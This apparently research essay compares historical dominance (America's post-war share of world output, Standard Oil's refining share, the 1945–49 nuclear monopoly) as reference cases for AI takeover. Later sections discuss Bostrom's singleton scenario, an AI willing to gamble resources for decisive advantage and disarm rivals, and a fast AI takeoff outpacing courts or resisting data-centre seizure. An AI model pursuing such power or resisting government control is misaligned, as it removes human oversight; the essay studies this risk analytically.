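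Since 2001 the main change has been China's growth. StatisticsTimes (2026), using IMF forecasts from October 2025, has China's economy $11.2 trillion smaller than America's in 2026 at market rates and $11.7 trillion larger at purchasing power parity. China's share on the second measure is about 20%. (Part of the American decline from 21% to 15% may be due to method, as Maddison and the IMF relied on different price surveys.)

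Using a half as the benchmark instead of the 1950 share of 27% makes a large difference to a forecast. The United States now produces 15% of world output. To return to 27%, its output would have to grow by a factor 2.1 times as large as the rest of the world's. To reach a half, the factor would have to be 5.7 times as large.

### What the share helped to buy

In 1944, delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods to design a new monetary system. Members would fix their currencies to the dollar, and the United States would exchange dollars for gold at $35 an ounce. John Maynard Keynes, who negotiated for Britain, had wanted a new international currency and rules that put pressure on countries with trade surpluses as well as those with deficits. The United States had the surplus and the money, and its plan largely prevailed. It also had enough votes in the new International Monetary Fund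 to block important changes by itself.

American money didn't always produce the result Washington wanted, even with a close ally. In 1946 the United States lent Britain $3.75 billion on condition that Britain start letting foreigners convert their pounds into dollars within a year of the loan taking effect. Britain complied in July 1947, but lost dollars so quickly that it suspended convertibility after five weeks.

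The Marshall Plan, which followed in 1948, gave Western Europe about $13 billion over four years, or roughly 1% of American output a year. Kennan thought having this much aid available would help Western Europeans defend their political independence. But no single official could direct American output. Congress was slow to act and planned to have a new agency run the aid as a "technical business operation", so Kennan expected that the State Department would hardly be able to use it as a flexible political tool.

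The United States also built alliances, founding NATO with eleven other countries in 1949 and signing defence treaties with Japan, the Philippines, Australia and New Zealand in 1951. Kennan had already named Japan and the Philippines in his review as the likely cornerstones of security in the Pacific. Most of these governments wanted American protection or dollars. The Soviet Union did not want either on the terms offered, so it turned down the Marshall Plan and made Poland and Czechoslovakia do the same.

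### Where it fell short

In 1947 the American economy was nearly three times the size of the Soviet one, and only the United States had atomic bombs. Soviet troops had occupied most of Eastern Europe by the end of the war, and these advantages did not get them out. In the State Department's *Résumé of World Situation* (November 1947), George Kennan expected Moscow to consolidate its hold on the region, and Communists took full control of Czechoslovakia three months later. Kennan also thought it "clearly unwise" for the United States to go on opposing Soviet expansion largely on its own, and wanted to rebuild local strength in Europe and Asia.

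After Japan's surrender, the United States gave China's Nationalist government about $2 billion in grants and credits, but the Communists won the civil war in 1949. Kennan had advised winding up American commitments in China as quickly as possible. He thought keeping Asian peoples out of Moscow's influence would take more effort "than our people would ever willingly concede".

The Korean War was a more direct test. In 1950 American output was six times China's in total and 22 times per head. Chinese troops entered the war that autumn and drove the American-led forces out of North Korea. The front later settled near the original border, and the armistice of 1953 left Korea divided. The United States raised its military spending to about 14% of GDP, but kept many of its forces for Europe and chose not to bomb China or use nuclear weapons. The stalemate therefore shows how much the United States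 could achieve with the effort and risk it was willing to accept, and is weaker evidence of what an all-out effort would have achieved.

### Thresholds for dominance

The countries that historians usually call dominant had very different shares of world output. *The Trajectory of the United States in the World-System* (Chase-Dunn, Giem and colleagues) uses Maddison's estimates to compare American hegemony with that of Britain in the nineteenth century and the Netherlands in the seventeenth. In Maddison's later tables, the Dutch had 1.1% of world GDP in 1700, Britain 9.0% in 1870 and the United States 27.3% in 1950. Their GDP per head was much more similar, at about 3.5 to 4.5 times the world average. Mandle (2025), which distinguishes world leadership from hegemony, uses an advantage in GDP per head as part of its measure of hegemony. GDP per head is not enough on its own, since Switzerland's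 was about 95% of the United States' in 1950.

Political scientists have proposed more specific tests. George Modelski and William Thompson based theirs on navies in *Seapower in Global Politics, 1494–1993* (1988). Power transition theory, which A. F. K. Organski introduced in *World Politics* (1958), compares the leader with its nearest challenger. William Wohlforth, in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), asked whether other states could balance the leader. Michael Beckley, in *The Power of Nations* (2018), subtracted the costs of running and defending a country from its resources. The table applies these tests to the United States in 1950.

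| Test | Threshold | Position in 1950 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelski and Thompson | Half of the naval capability of the global powers | Well over half | Dominant at sea |
| Power transition theory | Nearest challenger below about 80% of the leader's GDP | Soviet GDP at 35% | Clearly the leading power |
| Wohlforth | Too strong for any other state to counterbalance | Soviet military spending about equal to American | One of two superpowers |
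| Beckley | No fixed cut-off | Soviet net resources at about 10% | Far ahead |

Modelski and Thompson counted only states whose navies could operate across oceans, because a state needs such a navy to act far from home. Britain after 1815 also passes their test. But a fleet is of limited use against a large army, as Britain had found in Europe, and the American navy could not remove the Red Army from Poland. Their threshold therefore identifies a leader in long-distance trade and warfare, but not which states that leader can coerce.

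Power transition theorists consider a major war most likely when a dissatisfied challenger has between about 80% and 120% of the leader's strength. The Soviet Union never came close to that range on Maddison's figures, reaching 43% of American GDP in 1973. China's position depends on how its GDP is converted to dollars. In 2026 its GDP is about 66% of America's at market exchange rates, which is still below the range, but around 135% at purchasing power parity, which is already past it.

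Wohlforth's test is the strictest for 1950. He argued that the United States became the only superpower after the Soviet collapse in 1991, when it led in economic, military and technological strength at the same time. Yet the American share of world GDP at purchasing power parity fell from 27% in 1950 to 21% in 2001. The share of its chief rival, the Soviet Union and later its successor states, fell proportionally more, from 9.6% to 3.6%. If Wohlforth is right, a leader can become more dominant while its share falls, and a benchmark that leaves out the strongest rival will miss this.

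Beckley objects to measuring power by gross resources such as GDP or the number of soldiers. He argues, as Kennedy does about nineteenth-century China, that a poor, populous country has little to spare from a large GDP. He counts the cost of policing and protecting its people as well as feeding them. He multiplies GDP by GDP per head as a rough measure of what remains, and finds that this identifies the winners of past wars and disputes more often than the usual gross measures do.

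In 1950, American GDP was 2.9 times Soviet GDP, and American GDP per head was 3.4 times the Soviet level. Beckley's measure multiplies the two, which gives the United States a lead of nearly 10 to 1. The same measure ranks Britain above the Soviet Union, which few people in 1950 would have believed. It also makes the United States about 130 times as strong as China, at a time when Chinese troops were fighting it to a stalemate in Korea. The measure probably gives too little weight to what a centralised state can extract from poor people, and it leaves out distance and how much each side cares about the outcome. It may still be better than GDP for comparing what two countries could bring to a long contest, but a very large lead did not guarantee victory in a limited war on the rival's border.

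## Standard Oil's share of American oil refining

John D. Rockefeller founded Standard Oil in Cleveland, Ohio, in 1870, and in 1880 it controlled 90–95% of American oil refining capacity. Neither Britain nor the United States ever had nearly as large a share of world output. But refining was one stage of one industry in one country, and the whole firm probably never accounted for more than about 1.5% of American output. Standard also operated under a government that had the power to break it up and did so in 1911.

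### The share from 1870 to 1911

Williamson, Andreano and Menezes (1966), in *The American Petroleum Industry*, estimate Standard's share of refining capacity, the amount of crude oil that refineries could process in a day. Economist John McGee (1958), in *Predatory Price Cutting*, takes his figures from testimony in the antitrust case that led to Standard's break-up. Alex Epstein, a writer who defends Standard's business methods, gives a figure for 1873. The U.S. Bureau of Corporations' *Report of Commissioner of Corporations* (1907), based on a federal investigation, gives Standard's share of the crude oil that refineries actually processed in 1904.

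| Year | Standard's share | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1870 | about 10% | Refining business | McGee |
| 1873 | about a third | Refining business | Epstein |
| 1880 | 90–95% | Refining capacity | Williamson and colleagues |
| 1884 | about 75% | Refining capacity | Williamson and colleagues |
| 1888 | about 75% | Refining business | McGee |
| 1899 | 82% | Refining capacity | Williamson and colleagues |
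| 1904 | 84% | Crude oil processed | U.S. Bureau of Corporations |
| 1906 | 70% | Refining capacity | Williamson and colleagues |
| 1911 | 64% | Refining capacity | Williamson and colleagues |

The sources disagree most about the years just before the break-up. A straight line between the capacity shares for 1899 and 1906 gives about 73% for 1904, well below the Bureau's 84%. The gap may be because Standard ran its refineries closer to full capacity than its rivals did, especially if some of the rivals' plants were new. The peak share is also uncertain, because the testimony for 1879 counts firms "in harmony" with Standard as well as those it owned, and McGee was not sure what the figures meant.

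The government's lawyers gave higher figures. In *Oral Argument of Frank B. Kellogg, on Behalf of the United States*, Kellogg told the Supreme Court that Standard controlled between 85% and 97.5% of the business. The 90% figure in the Court's decision, *Standard Oil Company of New Jersey v. United States* (1911), comes from its summary of the government's complaint. When the Court listed what the government had proved, it described how Standard had combined its companies but gave no market share.

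Standard's share also varied by product. Between 1906 and 1911 it sold about 75% of the country's kerosene, the lamp oil that had been its main business, but 66% of the gasoline and 31% of the fuel oil. It pumped 11% of the crude oil in 1906. Its share of world refining was also lower than its American share, because Russian wells produced more crude than American ones for a few years around 1900.

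### How Standard won its share

Standard bought most of its competitors. According to the government's complaint, Standard had acquired all but three or four of Cleveland's 35 to 40 refineries by 1872. Epstein counts 26 other firms, of which Standard bought 21. Standard then bought refineries in Pittsburgh, Philadelphia, New York and elsewhere, often paying the owners in its own shares and keeping them on as managers. The government eventually counted 223 acquisitions, including 123 refineries. Standard dismantled at least 75 of the refineries and concentrated production in about 20 large plants.

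The Cleveland owners sold while railroads were threatening to raise their costs. In early 1872, Rockefeller and other refiners made a contract with the main oil-carrying railroads through the South Improvement Company. Its members would receive secret refunds, called rebates, on their own freight and payments, called "drawbacks", on their competitors' freight. For example, the official rate for shipping a barrel of crude to Cleveland would be 80 cents. A member would get 40 cents back, and the members would also receive 40 cents of the 80 that any outsider paid. Oil producers revolted, and the plan collapsed within months, before the railroads had carried any oil under it. By then, Standard had bought most of its Cleveland competitors. Some of them later said they had sold out of fear, which Rockefeller denied.

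Ordinary rebates continued after the plan collapsed. A big shipper that filled whole trains on a regular schedule was cheaper for a railroad to serve, so part of Standard's discount may have reflected real savings. Drawbacks are harder to defend this way, because Standard's shipments did not lower the railroad's cost of carrying a competitor's oil.

By the late 1870s Standard also had a near-monopoly on the pipelines that collected crude oil from the wells. An independent refiner could build a plant fairly cheaply but still had to get oil to it. A newspaper report on the Bureau's investigation, Black Virginia's *The Oil Trust Violates Law* (1907), says the Bureau attributed the monopoly and its profits largely to transport.

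Standard's early growth may also have made it more efficient. Vernon estimates in his blog post *The Standard Oil Story* that Standard and its predecessors increased production about twentyfold between 1865 and 1872, and that this could have cut their unit costs by more than 85%. That would mean saving about a third with each doubling of output, which seems high. Economies of scale could explain why Standard led the industry in 1872, but they don't explain how it came to hold nine-tenths of the industry, because other firms later built competitive refineries at modest cost. In 1906 an efficient plant that processed 2,400 barrels of mid-continent crude a day cost about $175,000.

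### Did Standard use predatory pricing?

Predatory pricing means selling below cost until competitors leave the market, then raising prices. *Revisiting the Revisionist History of Standard Oil* (Leslie 2012) recounts that for decades after 1911 most people believed Standard had grown this way. McGee argued that this would have been foolish. A firm with 75% of a market sells three times as much as its competitors combined, so if everyone's costs are equal, it also loses three times as much in a price war. The competitors can close temporarily and reopen when prices recover. Even if they go bankrupt, someone else can buy their plants. It would be cheaper to buy out the competitors at once and share some of the monopoly profits with them. Predatory pricing also can't explain how a firm with 10% of the market became strong enough to fight such a war.

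McGee then searched the trial record, which runs to more than 11,000 pages. He concluded that Standard had not used price cuts to drive out refiners, and found fewer than ten small dealers whose sale or disappearance seemed related to local price cuts. One witness blamed Standard's delivery wagons for ruining Cleveland's independent kerosene sellers. The number of these sellers fell from 115 in 1902 to 40 in 1908, but in that time the city went from no natural gas meters to about 84,000, so many of their customers had probably switched to gas.

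Economists have since found gaps in the logic. A firm that operates in many towns may gain from losing money in one if this frightens competitors elsewhere into selling their businesses cheaply. A firm known for paying well for refineries also encourages people to build them just to sell them. Dalton and Esposito (2007), in *Predatory Price Cutting and Standard Oil*, went through the same trial record and found considerable evidence of predatory pricing that McGee had left out. But price wars were probably not the main way Standard grew. Even the government said that Standard grew principally by combining previously independent firms.

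Elizabeth Granitz and Benjamin Klein argued in *Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"* (1996) that Standard's advantage came from helping the railroads run a cartel. The railroads repeatedly agreed to divide the oil traffic, but each was tempted to win more of it with secret discounts. Standard shipped enough oil to enforce the agreement by moving freight to any railroad that had received less than its share. In return, the railroads charged other refiners more. This would explain why competitors sold out cheaply and why newcomers did not quickly replace them, neither of which follows from McGee's account.

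Granitz and Klein's explanation fits the 1870s best. In 1879 independent producers opened the Tidewater pipeline across Pennsylvania's mountains, and oil no longer had to travel by rail. Citizendium's *Standard Oil Company* likewise credits long-distance pipelines and new oil fields with breaking down the barriers that protected Standard. Yet Standard still had 82% of refining capacity twenty years after Tidewater opened. By then it had built its own long-distance pipelines, so it could keep much of its control over transport without the railroads' help.

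### What the share was worth

Standard made large profits, but it could not charge whatever it liked. The average wholesale price of kerosene in New York fell from 26.6 cents a gallon in the late 1860s to 6.1 cents in the early 1890s. Williamson and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to shipping oil in bulk, and partly to cheaper refining. The price then rose to 9.4 cents in 1900–04, when crude oil was also more expensive.

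The journalist Ida Tarbell, Standard's most famous critic, thought the company had learned to be careful about raising prices. It made great profits by raising them in 1876 and 1877, but failed when it tried again in 1880. According to The Observatory's *Chapter 16*, an online copy of part of her history, this convinced the company that expensive oil weakened demand and attracted competitors. Benjamin Brewster, a Standard official, told federal investigators that if the price got too high, people would go back to making candles. Tarbell and McGee both say that Standard still charged more in towns where it faced little competition.

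### Why the share fell before the break-up

In the late 1870s nearly all of the crude oil for kerosene came from Pennsylvania. By 1911 the Appalachian fields, which include Pennsylvania's, produced only 11% of American crude, while California produced 37% and the mid-continent fields around Oklahoma 30%. Each new field gave other companies a source of oil that Standard did not control. At the first of these, Bradford in Pennsylvania, output grew so fast after 1876 that Standard couldn't lay pipes and build tanks quickly enough. Standard's share of refining capacity had fallen to about 75% by 1884, though it later regained some of what it had lost.

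Standard moved quickly into the Ohio and Indiana fields in the 1880s, but stayed out of the Texas Gulf Coast after the major oil discoveries there in 1901. Texas had already brought an antitrust case against its marketing affiliate. The local crude also yielded little kerosene, and Standard's managers expected better returns elsewhere. Standard bought only about 10% of the region's oil, which left plenty for new companies such as Gulf and the Texas Company (later Texaco). Some of the new firms did not need a refinery, because they could leave Gulf crude in the sun until the lighter parts evaporated and sell the rest as fuel.

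At the same time, demand was moving away from kerosene, Standard's strongest product. Kerosene's share of the value of refined products fell from 86% in 1879 to 45% in 1909, as customers bought more fuel oil and gasoline.

Standard kept growing even as its share shrank. If production followed capacity, its output of refined products rose by about 80% between 1899 and 1909, while its competitors' output roughly quadrupled. The ratio of Standard's refining capacity to that of all its competitors combined fell from at least 9 to 1 in 1880 to 4.6 to 1 in 1899 and 1.8 to 1 in 1911.

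### How small the firm was

According to Williamson and colleagues, the industry's output, including transport and retailing, was worth 1.25% of American net national product (national output minus wear on buildings and machines) in 1879 and 1.76% in 1904. If Standard had supplied 95% of all of that output in 1879, its share of net national product would have been about 1.2%. The Bureau's 84% for 1904 gives about 1.5%.

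These are upper limits, since Standard pumped only a small part of the crude and did little retailing. Refining alone was worth about 0.3% of national output in both years. The Timaru Herald (1907) reported a company official's testimony that Standard made $490 million in profit between 1899 and 1906. That was about $61 million a year, or about 0.3% of national output. America produced less than a fifth of world output at the time, so Standard's share of world output was below 0.3% even on the most generous estimate.

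A firm with 1.5% of national output has a leader-to-rest ratio of about 1 to 66. To reach half of national output, it would have to grow by a factor about 66 times as large as the rest of the economy's. Standard could not have come close to this by taking the last tenth of the refining business. An AI company could in principle sell to almost every industry, so the size of one industry need not limit it as it limited Standard.

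### The shares that courts treat as monopoly

The best-known American thresholds come from a 1945 case against the aluminium producer Alcoa. Judge Learned Hand wrote that over 90% of a market was enough for a monopoly, that 60% or 64% was doubtful, and that 33% was certainly not enough. He was comparing three measures of Alcoa's share, which was over 90% of new aluminium, 64% if recycled metal was counted, and 33% if the metal Alcoa used in its own products was also left out. Hand chose the first measure. By his test, Standard Oil's 64% of refining capacity in 1911 would have been doubtful.

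European Union courts set a lower threshold. Since a 1991 case about the chemical company AKZO, they have presumed that a firm with 50% of a market is dominant unless there are exceptional circumstances. Neither American nor EU law forbids a large share by itself. American courts also require proof that the firm gained or kept its monopoly by improper means, and EU law punishes the abuse of dominance. Courts in both systems look for power over prices or competitors, which is far less than a decisive strategic advantage.

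In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, where it handled about 90% of American queries, partly by paying Apple and other companies to make it the default search engine. In September 2025 he banned exclusive contracts of this kind and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors. But he let Google keep paying for default placement and refused to make it sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. Google appealed in January 2026. Google's share was close to Standard's peak share, but the remedy was much milder, so a court's finding of monopoly is little help in predicting what the government will do next.

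### Is Standard Oil an exception to Hanson's argument?

Hanson returned to his dispute with Yudkowsky in a 2019 blog post, *How Lumpy AI Services?*. He calls innovation lumpy when a few large advances account for most of the improvement. A firm that makes one of these can leap ahead of its competitors, but they can usually catch up if progress comes from many small advances spread over many firms. Hanson argued that innovation in most industries is not lumpy enough for one firm to dominate, and that people who expect a single AI project to take over need a reason to think AI will be different. He has also pointed out that citations are distributed about as unevenly in one academic field as in another, which suggests that no field depends unusually heavily on a few big ideas.

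Standard dominated its industry, but lumpy innovation had little to do with it. Many firms knew how to refine oil. Standard gained most of its market share before its most important technical advance, the Frasch process of the late 1880s, which removed sulphur from Ohio and Indiana crude. By 1899 three new competitors were using similar methods. The lumpy events in the industry were oil discoveries, which mostly helped Standard's rivals.

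Standard Oil shows that a firm can dominate an industry without a technical breakthrough, by buying its competitors and controlling something they all need. This does not refute Hanson's claim about innovation, but anyone who relies on his argument would have to check that an AI company could not dominate in the same way, for example by acquiring other developers or controlling the supply of advanced chips. Governments now review large mergers, which they did not do in the 1870s, so buying competitors is probably harder than it was for Rockefeller.

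### What carries over to an AI company

A company with most of the AI market could probably raise its prices and make it harder for others to compete, as Standard did. It would still depend on a government to enforce its contracts and protect its property, and that government could order it to split up. Standard had far more money than its competitors, but it could not resist such an order by force. It gave up its subsidiaries, leaving 34 separate companies. Its shareholders received stock in each, so the same people still owned the businesses, but no single company controlled them all.

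The government took a long time to break up Standard Oil. Ohio's supreme court declared the Standard trust illegal in 1892, but by 1899 its owners had regrouped under a New Jersey holding company. The federal government sued in November 1906 and won in May 1911. The Google case took almost five years from the first complaint to the order on remedies. Courts would have time to respond if an AI company pulled ahead over several decades, but a one-year takeoff would be over before such a case was decided. The government would then have to use faster powers, such as emergency orders or seizing data centres, and these would work only if the company was still too weak to resist them.

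## The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The United States owned 100% of the world's atomic bombs from July 1945, when it tested the first one, until the Soviet Union's test in August 1949. In those four years, the Soviet Union still tightened its control of Eastern Europe, blockaded West Berlin and built its own bomb.

The American share of the world's nuclear weapons was 100 percent both in 1945, when the United States had 2 bombs, and in early 1949, when it had more than 100. The leader-to-rest ratio doesn't distinguish these years either, because it is undefined when no other country has any bombs. The monopoly's value depended on how many bombs the United States had and what it could do with them.

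### The stockpile

The official figures below come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. The last column is from *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002* by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group whose researchers tracked nuclear arsenals. A megaton is the energy released by a million tons of TNT.

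| Year | Official stockpile | Total power (megatons) | NRDC's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 369 |

NRDC's figures are higher, but they appear to rest on the same data. Each one from 1945 to 1959 is the average of the official figures for that year and the next, rounded up where necessary. For example, NRDC's figure of 110 is halfway between the official figures of 50 and 170. NRDC's researchers evidently treated the official figures as mid-year counts and used them to estimate the stockpile at the end of each year. The two series differ so much because the stockpile was growing so fast.

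Norris, Cochran and Arkin put the American stockpile at 700 weapons by 1950, more than twice the official figure. They called their data preliminary and wrote before the government released its totals for 1949 to 1961. Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, dates that release to 1993 and accepts the official numbers.

Even the official numbers overstate how many bombs the United States could have used at short notice, since they include bombs that existed only as parts. In early 1947 the country probably had enough parts for seven bombs, but it had not fully assembled any.

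### Teams, bombers and bases

In September 1945, planners in the Army Air Forces asked for at least 123 atomic bombs and preferably 466. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought this was excessive. Production slowed after the war, and by 1946 the United States had fewer than a dozen cores, the uranium or plutonium parts that explode. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) adds that technical problems threatened to close part of the Hanford plant, which made the plutonium. When President Truman learned in 1947 how few bombs there were, he "looked grim and gray", according to someone who was there. Military planners thought they would need about 400 to defeat the Soviet Union, and official figures show that the stockpile did not pass 400 until 1951.

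The armed forces also lacked trained people to assemble the bombs they had. About forty specialists needed two days to assemble one bomb of the type used on Nagasaki. Of the 46 B-29 bombers that could carry atomic bombs at the end of the war, only 23 were still operational at the end of 1946. Weapons and Warfare, a popular military history site, gives 60 such bombers for late 1948 in one article, and more than 120 by January 1949, along with six assembly teams, in another. At least one of these bomber figures may be wrong, unless the articles count different things.

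B-29s could not fly from the United States to most Soviet targets and back, so an attack would have depended on bases in Britain, Egypt or Okinawa. The bomber crews needed five to six days to prepare and leave their base in New Mexico. They then had to collect the bombs from the civilian Atomic Energy Commission and fly to a forward base. The B-36 had the range to operate from American territory, but the Air Force did not fully deploy it until 1951.

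### The Harmon Report

In October 1948 the Secretary of Defense asked how an atomic attack would affect the Soviet war effort. Six officers, two each from the Army, Navy and Air Force, answered on 12 May 1949 in what historians call the Harmon Report, after the group's chairman, Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon. The report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949), assessed a war plan called TROJAN. Bombers would attack 30 Soviet cities in the first two weeks of a war and 40 more by the thirtieth day, using most of the stockpile. The declassified text omits the number of bombs, but historians put it at 133.

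The committee had to assume that every bomb would reach its target. Another group was studying how likely that was. The committee's estimates of severe damage were as follows.

| Soviet industry | Capacity severely damaged |
|---|---|
| High-octane aviation fuel | 70–95% |
| Aircraft engines | 65–80% |
| Oil refining | 60–75% |
| Synthetic rubber | 50–60% |
| Aircraft assembly | 45–55% |
| Raw steel | 35–50% |
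| Machine tools | 25–30% |
| Electric power | Negligible |

The committee did not have enough information about individual factories to assess industry as a whole, so it estimated how much of the area of Soviet cities the bombs would destroy and assumed that industry was spread in roughly the same way. This method gave an estimate of serious damage to 20–30% of industry, which the committee raised to 30–40% to allow for effects such as confusion, lost workers and damaged suppliers. It thought the Soviet Union could eventually repair this damage unless further attacks followed. Of the 28 million people in the target cities, as many as 2.7 million would die and another 4 million would be casualties.

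The committee did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender. It thought most Soviet people would see the bombing as proof that their government had been right about foreigners, and would become more willing to fight. The Soviet army could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, because its weapons and supplies would survive. Its strength would then decline as fuel and aircraft ran short.

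Harmon and colleagues still called the bomb the only means of quickly doing serious damage to the Soviet war effort, and wanted to be able to deliver as many as possible early in a war. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted most of the report but warned that its psychological conclusions were only "informed opinions". Still, the Navy and the Air Force were bitterly divided over spending on bombers that year, so it is significant that officers from both services agreed that bombing alone would not win.

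In the appendices, the committee considered an extreme case in which the bombing left the Soviet Union temporarily unable to attack. Even then, it thought the main gain would be time. Chaos might lead to anarchy or a rebuilt communist state, and a friendly government was likely only if Allied troops took control almost immediately. Intelligence estimates at the time put the Soviet army at 2.5 million men.

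The plan also assigned no bombs to Soviet atomic facilities, because American intelligence did not know enough about them. The committee had no evidence that attacking the 70 cities would destroy a significant part of the Soviet atomic programme. So the United States could have used most of its bombs on the Soviet Union and still failed to preserve its monopoly.

### Attempts to turn the monopoly into influence

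Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with at the London conference of foreign ministers in September 1945. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket and conceded very little. The conference ended without agreement.

The United States next offered to give up the monopoly, with conditions. In June 1946 its representative at the United Nations, the financier Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or control the world's uranium mines and every dangerous nuclear plant. The authority would inspect all countries, and no Security Council member could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages, once the controls were working.

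The Soviet Union wanted a ban on atomic weapons first and controls later, the reverse of Baruch's plan. Under his plan it would have had to open its territory and stop its own weapons work while the Americans still had bombs. It also expected to lose most votes. In December 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission backed the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council. It is doubtful that any version could have succeeded, since Stalin had ordered an all-out programme to build a bomb in August 1945.

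In June 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin. In July the United States sent about 60 B-29s to Britain. Many newspapers took the planes to be atomic bombers, but none of them could carry an atomic bomb, and all the bombs stayed in the United States. Moscow may well have known how weak the threat was, because Donald Maclean, a British diplomat in Washington with access to secret atomic discussions, was a Soviet spy.

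The blockade lasted another ten months after the bombers left for Britain, and ended on the date of the Harmon committee's report. By then an airlift had delivered about 1.6 million tons of supplies to the city. The Soviet Union did not shoot down the transport planes, and fear of atomic war may have been one reason. But the Soviets also had good reasons to avoid a conventional war with the United States, so we can't tell from the crisis how much the bomb contributed to their restraint.

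### Proposals for preventive war

In early 1946, Groves came close to proposing a preventive war, an attack on a rival before it can become more dangerous. He wrote that a realistic United States would destroy any potential enemy's capacity to make atomic weapons. Three years later, the Harmon committee found that the Americans did not know where much of that capacity was.

Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a summary of a chapter in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, names the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann as supporters of preventive nuclear war. The claim is partly right about Russell. In 1946 he argued for pressing the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic energy, even at the risk of war. In a speech at Westminster School in November 1948, he presented the choice as war before the Soviet Union had atomic bombs, war afterwards,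 or submission. Newspapers reported that he wanted an immediate attack, but he denied wanting one.

For several years in the 1950s Russell also denied having supported preventive war. In a 1959 BBC interview he acknowledged that he had wanted to threaten war if the Soviet Union kept refusing the Baruch Plan. He had expected it to give in, but he accepted that nobody should make such a threat without being prepared to carry it out. Russell therefore supported an ultimatum that could have led to a preventive war, which is different from wanting a surprise attack.

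Von Neumann seems to have gone further, but the evidence is weaker. His best-known remark on the subject, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?", comes from an article in *Life* magazine in February 1957, shortly after his death. The article dates the remark to 1950, after the monopoly had ended, though people often quote it as advice from the late 1940s. He was certainly a hawk, but the remark is poor evidence of what he recommended during the monopoly.

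The government adopted none of these ideas. NSC 68, a secret policy paper from April 1950, rejected preventive war because Americans would find it morally repugnant and because an atomic attack alone would probably not make the Soviet leaders surrender.

### How the monopoly ended

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 in what is now Kazakhstan. A few days later an American weather plane picked up radioactive dust over the North Pacific, and Truman announced the news on 23 September. In July, the Central Intelligence Agency had estimated that the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. Groves had thought it might take up to twenty years. The Americans therefore had a four-year lead but did not know how long it would last, which would have made it difficult to plan around.

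The Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of the one used on Nagasaki. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had given Soviet agents a detailed description of that design in 1945. Theodore Hall, a younger physicist there, independently passed on some of the same information. David Greenglass, a machinist, added rough sketches.

Historians usually estimate that this spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years. It spared Soviet scientists from trying designs that would not work, but they still had to find uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium. Their first reactor started in December 1946, and the one that made the plutonium for the test started in June 1948. They also had their own design for a lighter and more powerful bomb, but Stalin's security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, insisted on using the proven American design first. They successfully tested their own design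 in 1951.

Some of the most valuable information was public. After Hiroshima everyone knew that an atomic bomb would work, and in August 1945 the American government published an official history of the project that described the main ways of making fissile material. Perfect security at Los Alamos would probably have extended the monopoly into the early 1950s, but it seems unlikely that the monopoly could have lasted indefinitely.

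### Could the United States have formed a singleton?

Bostrom argues that the United States may have had a decisive military advantage during the monopoly, or at least been able to get one. He describes two ways it might have used this to form a singleton. It could have built up its arsenal and threatened to destroy the industry behind any other country's nuclear programme, carrying out the threat if necessary. Or it could have bargained for a strong world government with a nuclear monopoly and no vetoes. He regards the Baruch Plan as an attempt at a version of the second approach. Russell's proposal combined the two by using the threat of war to get the plan accepted.

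Bostrom then asks why a human government might hold back from using such an advantage, and whether an AI would have the same reasons. One reason is risk aversion. Most people would not bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and a state would not normally risk all its territory to gain another tenth. But an AI might value resources in proportion to their quantity. Suppose it has 100 units and could gamble them for a 60% chance of ending with 200 and a 40% chance of ending with nothing. The average result is 120 units, so this AI would take the gamble, while most governments would not.

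Another reason is internal politics. A group with 60% support might be able to seize power from the other 40%, but its members would have to worry about who would be pushed out next. Dialogue Review also cites the suffering and moral harm that bombing roughly twenty Soviet cities would have caused. Bostrom thinks a single AI could avoid internal factions, and that a sufficiently advanced one might be able to disarm its rivals without killing anybody.

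These are reasonable grounds for expecting some AIs to use an advantage that a government would not, but they explain American behaviour in the 1940s less convincingly. If the United States could not have defeated and then controlled the Soviet Union without unacceptable losses, its restraint needs no special explanation, and an AI in the same position might have held back too. An AI also might not value resources in this way, and one that runs as many copies with different instructions could have its own coordination problems.

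### Christiano on abruptness

Christiano usually expects gradual technological progress, but in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* he treats the atomic bomb as an exception. He thinks the case for a sudden jump is much stronger for the bomb than for any other technology, mainly for physical reasons. Chemical explosives release energy by rearranging atoms, while nuclear explosives release far more energy per kilogram from atomic nuclei, and nothing falls in between. Engineers also could not start with a very weak, cheap nuclear bomb and improve it, because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material.

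The cost per death fell less abruptly. Christiano puts the cost of firebombing at about $10,000 per death and assumes that an atomic bomb would kill about 100,000 people. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, so with only two bombs, the cost per death was about the same as for firebombing. If each further bomb cost $25 million, a stockpile of 100 would have cost about $4.5 billion in total. That is $450 per death, around twenty times cheaper than firebombing. But the Harmon committee's estimate implies only about 20,000 deaths per bomb if the plan used 133 bombs, which would make the stockpile only about four times cheaper.

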